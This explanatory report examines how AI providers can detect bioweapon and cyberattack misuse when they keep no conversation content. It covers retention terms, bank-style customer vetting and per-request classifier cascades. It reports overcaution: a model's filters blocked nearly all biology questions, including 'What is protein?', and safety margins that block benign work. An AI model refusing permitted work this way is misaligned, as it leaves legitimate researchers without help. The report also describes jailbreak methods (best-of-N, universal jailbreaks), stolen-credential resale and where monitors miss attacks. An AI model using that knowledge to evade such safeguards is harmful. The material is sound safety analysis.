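# Detecting dangerous misuse of AI when the provider keeps no conversation content

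## What zero data retention removes and what it leaves

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to approved business customers. Most of these customers build a model into their own software, which sends requests to the provider through an application programming interface (API).

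Zero data retention (ZDR) protects confidential material but makes misuse harder to find. Providers normally look for misuse partly by storing conversations for a while and examining them. Under ZDR they lose the customer content, meaning the prompts, files and responses. They can still keep derived signals, which are anything they compute from the content and keep after it is gone. Examples include a prompt's score from a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) and a running count of high scores.

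### The misuse in question

Providers forbid many uses of their models, including spam and fraud. Catastrophic misuse is a much narrower category: the deliberate use of a model to cause harm on a very large scale. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) identified two main cases. One is bioterrorism, where a model helps someone design and make a deadly pathogen. The other is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The precedent is Triton, malware that attackers used in 2017 to try to disable safety mechanisms at petrochemical plants in the Middle East. This second case has become more pressing since that commentary appeared. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI classes GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a step above the "High" it gave GPT-5.6 Cyber.

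The concern in both cases is uplift, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what they could do without it. A student who asks how a virus enters a cell gets almost none, since any textbook has the answer. Someone who is already growing a dangerous organism and asks why the culture keeps failing might get a great deal from a reply that reads like ordinary laboratory advice. The topic of a conversation is therefore a poor guide to its danger. The detail of the answer and the situation of the person asking matter more, and someone who reads the whole exchange can judge those far better than someone who sees only a score.

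### One request under four sets of terms

Suppose a hospital's software sends a doctor's notes to an OpenAI model and asks for a summary. The request includes a key that identifies the hospital's account. Automated classifiers check the text, the model writes the summary, and OpenAI's servers send it back. A zero data retention contract governs what remains after these steps and makes little difference to the steps themselves.

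By default, OpenAI generates an abuse monitoring log for all API use and keeps it for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs it to protect its services or a third party from harm. The log may hold the notes, the summary and the classifier outputs. OpenAI may also hold a second copy, because some features have to save data to work. OpenAI calls this saved data application state. If the hospital's software uses the Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, OpenAI stores the response for at least 30 days unless the software turns storage off.

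Modified Abuse Monitoring, an OpenAI setting that also needs the company's approval, only keeps the notes and the summary out of the abuse log. The features still save state. A hospital that chose this setting without changing its storage option would still have a month of summaries on OpenAI's servers.

ZDR keeps customer content out of the abuse log in the same way, and OpenAI also treats every request as one the customer asked it not to store, regardless of the storage option. If the software asks for the summary in background mode, the response still stays on disk for roughly ten minutes until the software collects it. Encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation may stay on the machine that ran it for up to 24 hours so that repeated prompts run faster. If the hospital uploads a file through the Files API, OpenAI keeps it until someone deletes it, because ZDR does not cover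 that interface.

Anthropic makes a similar promise. According to its *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the response. It also excludes features that require storage, such as batch jobs, which it holds for 29 days. The API does not block ZDR customers from using those features, but ZDR does not cover the data involved. Anthropic also excludes its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, and requires 30 days of retention for them unless it expressly agrees otherwise.

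Anthropic's pages differ slightly on how long it keeps data from customers without ZDR. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic says it deletes API data within 30 days. In its developer documentation, it says it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. The two statements are consistent if 30 days is the maximum.

The table gives the terms as they stood in November 2026.

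| | OpenAI default | OpenAI Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI ZDR | Anthropic ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Not in abuse logs, except certain flagged images and files | Not in abuse logs, except certain flagged images and files | Not stored, unless flagged (up to 2 years) or the law requires it |
| Responses | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Not in abuse logs | Not in abuse logs | Same as prompts |
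| Classifier results | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Probably kept | Probably kept | Kept |
| Account and billing data | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Application state | Varies by interface; at least 30 days for the Responses API | As default | None on eligible interfaces, apart from short-lived residues | None for eligible features, apart from short-lived residues |

The two entries marked "probably" rest on inference. OpenAI describes its abuse logs as containing customer content "as well as" metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs, and its privacy settings exclude only the customer content. The better evidence is that OpenAI limits a ZDR customer's access once suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds. It could hardly apply a threshold across requests without keeping some kind of tally. Anthropic, by contrast, tells ZDR customers outright that it retains the results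 of its "User Safety" classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

### The standing exceptions

Both companies keep what the law requires them to keep. In May 2025, in a copyright suit over the use of *New York Times* articles to train language models, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as the law firm Duane Morris recounts in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). OpenAI told ordinary API customers in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order covered their data. It told ZDR customers that the order did not cover theirs, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and answers and so had no logs of them to preserve. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025.

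Child sexual abuse material is the second exception. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, and if the classifier detects possible abuse material, the company keeps the image for a person to review, under all of its privacy settings. US law requires providers to report such material when they find it but, as de Mello Barreto points out, does not require them to search for it, so OpenAI scans by choice. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) extended the time that providers must preserve the contents of a report from 90 days to one year.

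Anthropic adds a third and much wider exception. Under its ZDR agreements, it does not store inputs or outputs "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse or harm". If its automated systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It keeps the classification scores from ordinary business customers' flagged chats for up to seven years, and gives no separate period for customers with ZDR.

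Zero data retention (ZDR) therefore means different things at Anthropic and OpenAI. If a ZDR customer's prompt looks like a request for help with a pathogen, Anthropic may keep the text and have someone read it. OpenAI can block and count the request, but its staff cannot read the text afterward unless the company has first given that customer written notice that it is withdrawing ZDR for particular models. Anthropic's exception is wider, but it applies only when a classifier flags the request at the time. If the classifier misses a request, neither company keeps the text.

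### Why customers ask for it

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI describes customers who handle financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. These customers must satisfy regulators, keep promises to their own clients and guard against competitors. An intruder may steal anything a provider stores, or an employee may read it. A court may also order the provider to keep it, as happened with the data of a great many API customers in the *New York Times* case.

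Whether the law requires zero data retention (ZDR) is less clear than sales material suggests. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, a vendor's page, treats the gap between 30-day deletion and ZDR as critical for anyone bound by HIPAA (the US health privacy law), attorney-client privilege (the rule that shields what clients tell their lawyers) or financial confidentiality. Anthropic takes a different view on HIPAA. It directs organisations with patient data to a separate HIPAA arrangement, built on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells them that they do not also need ZDR. On that reading, an American hospital that insists on ZDR is going further than HIPAA requires, though it may reasonably want to. A law firm has perhaps the strongest case for ZDR, since the other side in a lawsuit would want its clients' secrets, and demands for stored logs come from lawsuits.

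### What investigators do with stored logs

When a provider does keep conversations, its investigators put them to five main uses. ZDR affects each one differently.

1. They confirm or dismiss alerts. An alert is an automated notice that activity may be misuse, before anyone has confirmed it. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company describes trained reviewers who read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems miss intent and nuance. OpenAI's ZDR takes this away. Anthropic's leaves the flagged session and removes the unflagged ones around it.

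2. They search backwards. An investigator who learns of a new trick for getting past a model's refusals can look through the past month for earlier uses of it. ZDR takes this away almost entirely. The loss matters most for attacks that look harmless one request at a time. In Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

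3. They link accounts. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. ZDR takes away only part of this. Names and payment details survive, and so does the safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that OpenAI recommends its customers attach to every request, in hashed (scrambled) form so that it carries no personal information. Similar wording across two accounts, which might have given the same person away, does not survive.

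4. They improve the detector. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-4, the safety document that accompanied that model, that it investigated anomalies in API traffic to learn about new types of abuse. With ZDR traffic an analyst can see that something odd happened to the counts and cannot read what it was. Nor can the analyst read a sample of blocked requests to find out how many were innocent.

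5. They supply evidence. Police who ask what a suspect obtained from the model will get account details and perhaps a record of scores. ZDR takes away the conversation, unless a classifier flagged it and the provider is one that keeps flagged text.

Like end-to-end encryption, ZDR leaves the provider without conversation content that could help police investigate misuse afterwards. De Mello Barreto notes that Meta can neither detect abuse material on WhatsApp, which it encrypts by default, nor help the police investigate it later. A ZDR provider can still check for misuse as it happens, because it handles the text in readable form while the model is working on it and can run any check it likes during that time.

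### The comparison with banks

Under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, banks have spent decades looking for rare crimes among ordinary customers. The rules require them to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. Know your customer (KYC) is the duty to establish who a customer is and what business to expect from them. Transaction monitoring is the search for activity that does not fit that expectation, which large banks typically automate. When a US bank suspects a crime, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the Treasury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the duty begins at $5,000 and extends to transactions that are out of character for the customer and for which the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days from first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it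 has no suspect, and it may not tell the customer. Regulators concede in FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, that no bank can detect every illicit transaction that passes through it.

An AI provider can copy much of this, but not the record-keeping. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of records and retention period* requires a bank to keep its required records for five years. If the ordinary course of business produces no record of a covered transaction, the bank must write one. A ZDR provider promises its customers roughly the opposite. Under the FFIEC manual, banks review their sales of cashier's checks and money orders over 30, 60 or 90 days to find payees who appear repeatedly. A provider that has honoured its ZDR contract has no past conversations to review, even from last week.

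The Supreme Court upheld the bank rules in 1974, but de Mello Barreto argues that conversations with an AI can expose intimate thoughts in a way that bank records do not, and that courts may therefore want stronger safeguards before they accept a similar duty for AI providers. A payment record contains only an amount, a date and two parties, so it is closer to the account data and counts that a ZDR provider still holds than to a conversation. Such records work well for detecting money laundering, which shows up in the pattern of payments, but help with a pathogen shows up in the words of a conversation. Banking practice therefore carries over most easily to the steps that never depended on the words, beginning with the check on who the customer is.

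## Checking who the customer is before granting unlogged access

Vetting happens before a customer sends its first request, and it is the only safeguard that needs no conversation content. A provider can ask for a company registration or a laboratory's biosafety approval and keep the documents for years without breaking any promise not to store prompts. Vetting matters more under ZDR because a provider that approves the wrong customer will have few records to review later.

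### How a bank gets to know a customer

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a US bank to collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify these details and reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. A company might show its articles of incorporation or a business licence, and the bank can also consult a public database or ask other banks for references. The bank must also check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists and decide in advance when a failed check means refusing the account, closing it or reporting the customer.

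A registration certificate proves that a company exists, but not who controls it. Banks therefore have to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. According to FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, another chapter of the examiners' manual, the threshold is a 25 percent stake, even if the customer is low-risk. Five partners with equal stakes would all fall below it, but the bank must also identify one person who runs the company.

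The bank then works out what the account is for. For a low-risk customer, the type of business and the type of account may be enough. For a riskier one, the bank may ask for financial statements, the source of the money, the main customers and suppliers, and the amount of cash it should expect. The answers give the bank a baseline, so if it knows a restaurant takes in $20,000 a week, it will notice when the restaurant deposits $200,000.

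The bank uses this information to rate the customer's risk, considering the customer's line of business, the products it uses and the places where it operates. No single factor necessarily determines the rating. Customers rated high-risk get enhanced due diligence, which means more questions at the start and closer review afterwards. FFIEC warns examiners that a wrong rating can have a "cascading effect", weakening other controls that depend on it.

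Many banks also update their customer files on a fixed cycle, though US rules do not require one. The rules require an update when the bank's normal monitoring turns up a material change, such as a new owner or activity that does not fit the customer's profile. A bank may add periodic reviews where it thinks the risk justifies them.

The ownership step has lost some of its support in 2026. The Corporate Transparency Act, a separate law, had required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In August, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies and said it would delete what Americans had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the requirement. The exemption stands while the case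 proceeds, according to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* points out that the August rule left in place banks' own duty to collect ownership information. FinCEN had already relaxed that duty in a February order. According to a summary by the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a bank no longer has to identify a company's owners every time the company opens an account. It now has to do so only when the company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answer, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

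An AI provider loses little directly, because the law had opened the federal database to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. But a provider that wants to know who owns an American start-up has to ask the start-up and then find its own way to check the answer.

FinCEN has also proposed letting banks shift attention and resources from lower risks to higher ones. That is sensible if the ratings are right.

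### HSBC's rating of Mexico

HSBC Bank USA badly underrated the risk from Mexico. It rated customers mainly by country, in four grades: standard, medium, cautionary and high. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which the bank accepted as true when it settled the case, it kept Mexico in the lowest grade from at least 2006 until May 2009, even though the State Department had named Mexico a "jurisdiction of primary concern" for money laundering in 2000 and many compliance officers at the bank knew this.

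The grade did so much damage because the bank had knowingly set the software that checked wire transfers for suspicious patterns to skip customers in standard- and medium-risk countries, unless the customer itself was rated high-risk. HSBC Mexico, a sister company with serious compliance problems, might well have earned a high rating on its own record. But HSBC Bank USA had a written policy of doing no due diligence on sister companies, so it never gathered the facts that would have raised the rating. The parent group knew about the problems in Mexico and did not tell the American bank.

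As a result, more than 316,000 transactions from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion, went through without automated monitoring. Across all standard- and medium-risk countries, the unmonitored total was more than $200 trillion in four years. The bank also bought over $9.4 billion in US banknotes from HSBC Mexico between July 2006 and December 2008. It had stopped its monthly checks on banknote trades with sister companies about two months after FinCEN warned banks that smugglers were carrying drug cash into Mexico.

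Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Agrees to Pay $1.9 Billion To Resolve Money Laundering Case* (2012) reports that the bank's settlement included a $1.256 billion forfeiture. At least $881 million in drug money went through the bank. Lanny Breuer, the assistant attorney general who announced the settlement, said traffickers handed over cash in boxes made to fit the teller windows at HSBC Mexico's branches.

The wrong rating for Mexico was one of several obstacles to catching the traffickers. The drug money that prosecutors traced equals about 0.13 percent of the $670 billion, so even a good system would have had to find it among many ordinary payments. The bank also had too few reviewers. In March 2008, four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 wire alerts a month, or roughly 150 to 180 each per working day. By the time of the settlement, the bank had about 430 people doing this work. A correct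 rating would have given the four employees even more alerts to review, and they might still have missed the traffickers. But because of the wrong rating, the traffickers' wire transfers never reached the review queue, so the employees had no chance of catching them there.

An AI provider would repeat HSBC's mistake if it switched off its classifiers for customers with a rating such as "trusted enterprise". Investigators could add up what HSBC had missed from the bank's records, but a provider under ZDR would not have the records to do the same. A low-risk rating can reasonably spare a customer some paperwork, but the provider should keep screening that customer's requests.

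### What AI providers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish few requirements for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval and accept "additional requirements", and it makes approved customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Anthropic takes requests through its sales team and enables ZDR for one organisation at a time, so approval does not carry over to a customer's other organisations. For Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic limits ZDR to "qualified accounts". Neither company's public documentation lists the evidence an applicant must provide.

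Both companies ask for far more before they loosen a model's safeguards. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology.

Security teams apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis. An individual can get it with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, while an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access covers attacks on systems whose owners have authorised the test. Only organisations can apply, for at most 75 people. An in-house team must show that its company runs a serious security programme, for example with a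 current audit certificate. It must also show that it can do the work, through professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. Specialized Access, for at most 25 people, covers systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

These checks resemble a bank's enhanced due diligence. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and will not usually accept a LinkedIn profile. It still has to take the customer's word for a good deal. Organisations in the upper two tiers attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's software can block access until a customer's login keys meet the rules, but it cannot confirm that anyone ran a background check.

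Anthropic normally requires data retention from everyone in the cyber programme, so customers give up some privacy in return for looser safeguards. However, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models may combine ZDR with looser cyber safeguards when it works on its own systems. Anthropic describes this as a stopgap for Mythos 5.2 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system of customer-held records, becomes available. Vetting matters a great deal for these customers, because Anthropic has relaxed their safeguards and does not keep logs of their conversations.

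Biologists go through separate programmes. Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants by September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must name someone to watch for insider threats, report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours, and tell OpenAI if its answers on the application change. Banks also update their customer records when circumstances change, but a bank is supposed to notice the change itself, while OpenAI relies on the customer to report it.

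### Proposals to make the checks compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI run these programmes under their own contract terms. The best-known proposals for a legal duty to check customers would apply further up the supply chain, to companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies identify any customer who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They saw a gap in US export controls because a foreign company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. A high threshold would exempt nearly all ordinary cloud customers.

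In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal was based on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on foreign abuse of cloud services and one from October 2023 on AI. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, removing the main basis for the reports on training. He did not revoke the 2021 order, which he had signed in his first term.

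Neither scheme would have done much about the misuse discussed here. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but asking a finished model why a lab culture keeps failing takes almost none. A cloud company might know exactly who rents its chips but nothing about the people who send questions to the models running on them. The US government has since intervened more directly in model access. Anthropic restored Claude Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government lifted export controls on the model and approved the move.

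### Three applicants

Suppose a large bank, a biotechnology firm and a reseller all ask an AI provider for ZDR, and the provider approves all three on January 1, 2027. The bank wants to summarise documents and write code. The biotechnology firm is eight months old, has 12 employees and modifies viruses to deliver gene therapies. The reseller packages the model for its own clients. The table applies the banks' method to these three customers, with illustrative ratings and dates.

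| | Large bank | New biotechnology firm | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Low for biology, medium for cyber | High for biology, low for cyber | High for both until the provider knows the clients |
| Evidence | Banking licence, named security lead, expected monthly volume for each use | Registration, owners and investors, laboratory address, biosafety approval, senior scientists' records, organisms it works with | Registration, owners, written procedure for checking clients, list of clients and their uses |
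| ZDR | Yes, for the bank's own staff and software | Yes, on general models with full biology safeguards | Only client by client, after the provider has vetted each one |
| Other limits | Separate workspace and named users for security testing | Any less restricted biology model only in a separate workspace with 30-day retention | A stable code for each client; no onward resale |
| Renewal date | January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027, and whenever it adds a client |

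Each applicant gets a separate rating for each kind of danger, because with a single rating the bank would look safe and the provider might overlook its security testers, who write attack code as part of their job. The separate workspace for the biotechnology firm is practical because Anthropic already lets a ZDR customer turn on 30-day retention in one workspace without changing the others. The reseller's rating reflects how little the provider knows about the people who will type the prompts.

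The biotechnology firm has a high rating because its ordinary work looks like the misuse that the provider is trying to find, not because its honesty is in doubt. This resemblance makes misuse through a stolen login harder to detect. Suppose a classifier for dangerous biology normally flags 5 of the bank's requests a month and 3,000 of the biotechnology firm's. Someone then steals a login at each company and sends 40 requests from each that the classifier flags. The bank's count rises from 5 to 45, which is easy to notice. The biotechnology firm's count rises from 3,000 to 3,040. Even if its flags arrived purely at random, the monthly count would typically vary by about 55 (the square root of 3,000), so the provider could not distinguish the extra 40 from normal variation.

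A profile of expected activity is most useful for customers whose work doesn't involve the dangerous subject, and much less useful for those who work on it every day. These specialists are also the customers with laboratories, which is the best argument for keeping records of a specialist firm's most sensitive work even if the firm passes every check.

### Where vetting fails

Someone who steals a vetted customer's login gets the access that the customer was vetted for. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a foreign-based group had collected customers' login details from public websites, used them to access AI services, and resold that access with instructions for making harmful content. Providers can limit how long a stolen key works. Anthropic's cyber programme required customers to replace keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 even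 its lowest tier no longer allows static or long-lived keys. OpenAI's 24-hour deadline helps only after the customer has noticed the theft. Under ZDR, the customer may be the only one with a record of what the thief asked.

Other attackers avoid the checks by opening their own accounts. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. These companies want bulk output and can get it through ordinary accounts, so their success is weak evidence of how well the stricter programmes would keep attackers out. However, someone seeking help with a weapon might need only one account.

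Front companies are a slower route. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, bought chemicals for its weapons through companies it had set up. Some of Anthropic's requirements would make this harder. A small security firm without the usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certifications, and a client reference or similar proof of work from the past 12 months. A group could wait a year, but it would find it harder to recruit two certified testers and show proof of recent work. Ownership checks also help, unless the people behind the company register the shares in someone else's name.

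Insiders are probably the hardest case. Bruce Ivins researched anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and the Justice Department concluded that he mailed the anthrax spores that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. If the department was right, the attacker would have passed almost any vetting an AI provider could devise, because he had a verifiable identity, a suitable employer and decades of relevant research. Background checks look for past misconduct, and OpenAI's requirement of a named person to watch for insider threats depends on how well that person does the job.

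Stricter vetting also burdens honest applicants, especially small laboratories. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. It offers relief to select institutions that already have service agreements, and they apply through their account representative, which a three-person laboratory is unlikely to have. Anthropic told scientists in August 2026 that, while it built its access programme, its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions, and biologists and chemists would have to use its Opus-class models.

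Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem, because the cheapest way for a bank to handle a risky type of customer is to refuse all of them. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* encourages banks to manage the risk of each relationship instead of turning away whole categories. An AI provider could do the same for biology by accepting different proof from small applicants, much as Anthropic does for small security firms. A new laboratory might offer a letter from the university biosafety committee that oversees it, or the registration of the shared facility where it rents a bench. A laboratory that can produce neither could still have ZDR on a general model with the biology safeguards left on, which would keep its research confidential without giving it access to the less restricted model.

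## Screening each request while it is being processed

Per-request screening runs automated checks on each prompt and its response in isolation, while the provider is processing them. Every form of zero data retention (ZDR) allows this because the checks don't need stored conversations. A laboratory that has ZDR on a general model still sends every prompt through the model's biology safeguards, which rely on this screening.

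### The sequence of checks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one such system, a filter that Anthropic researchers built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first check is a linear probe, a classifier that needs very little computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it produces thousands of internal values, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

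The probe keeps running while the model writes its answer. The system uses a moving average of the probe's scores so that one odd word does not stop a harmless reply. The average requires holding only a single number from one token to the next, which suits ZDR well.

If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the task. This classifier examines the response together with the prompt. The system then combines the two scores:

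final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks anything above 1.0, and a student's question about viruses gets 2.0 from the probe and −1.0 from the stronger classifier. The final score is 0.65, so the system answers the question, which the probe alone would have blocked.

Anthropic ran this system silently on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The probe has to escalate far more exchanges than the system flags, because the stronger classifier never examines an exchange that the probe lets through. Similarly, HSBC's reviewers never saw the wire transfers that the bank's software skipped.

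According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first check is instead a fast topic classifier that determines whether the content concerns biology at all. If it does, the classifier triggers a second check that uses more compute. This probably works well for a bank, but a biotechnology firm would send most of its work to the second check.

Once a classifier flags an exchange, the provider can refuse the request, cut off the response partway through or hand the request to a less capable model. If the provider cuts off a response that it was sending word by word, the user keeps the part that has already arrived. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists secretly slowing the model down or making its answers worse as a more experimental option in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The Forum warns that this could badly mislead a legitimate user flagged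 by mistake.

The last step is to store a result. Under ZDR, this can be a short derived record with details such as the account, time, category of harm, score and action taken. Anthropic may also keep the flagged text.

### How Claude Fable reroutes sensitive requests

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* is the most detailed public account of how Fable reroutes blocked requests, and it covers versions 5 and 5.1. It explains that classifiers check every request, including files, search results and anything else the model reads. Most blocked requests can go to a model from the less capable Opus family instead. Opus 5 takes biology and chemistry requests, and Opus 4.8 takes offensive cybersecurity requests. The Opus models have their own safeguards and may block the request again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current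 Fable model keeps its cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

In Anthropic's apps this switch happens automatically, and the user is notified. Customers who use the API have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops and returns a code with the reason. Most ZDR customers use the API, so this is the default for them. Most of them also have to accept 30-day retention to use Fable, though Anthropic has told some organisations that they may use it with ZDR.

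For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
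| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic blocks part of the third group, and occasionally some of the fourth, as a safety margin, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The margin was widest in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Asking "What is protein?" led to a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026 and cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 could then answer everyday health questions and more clinical ones, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

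Rerouting makes a false alarm less harmful, since a researcher gets a weaker answer instead of none. An attacker gets that weaker answer too, unless the Opus safeguards block it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an Anthropic exercise that give a rough idea of the gap between the models. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without a model would have taken 15 working days for work done with Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. On that measure, the weaker model gave more than half as much help. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the exercise compared the models' abilities, not their filters.

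### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters named after their "constitution", a written list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to generate many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

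Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard so that its owner can fix it. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. An updated version held up about as well in tests on artificial examples, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and needed 23 percent more computing power.

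The 2025 version judged the prompt and the response separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together, so they built an "exchange classifier" that examines the response in the context of the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more computation. They offset that increase by screening everything with a smaller classifier first, then saved far more computation by replacing the smaller classifier with the probe.

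The probe has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. The researchers therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position in proportion to e^(average score). A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the innocent opening has almost no influence. The finished probe missed about 1.4 percent of attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason not to let it block anything on its own.

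To test the full systems, Anthropic offered bounties to outside red-teamers. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. Language models graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted as a success if it met at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

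| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The latest system adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model, assuming the rebuilt 2025 design cost about as much as the original. At that cost, a provider has little financial reason to exempt anyone from screening.

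The gain in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between rounds. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the programme found some for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools.

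Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one and to 49 percent under the other. The difference between the two worried the researchers because a new attack might reduce accuracy less.

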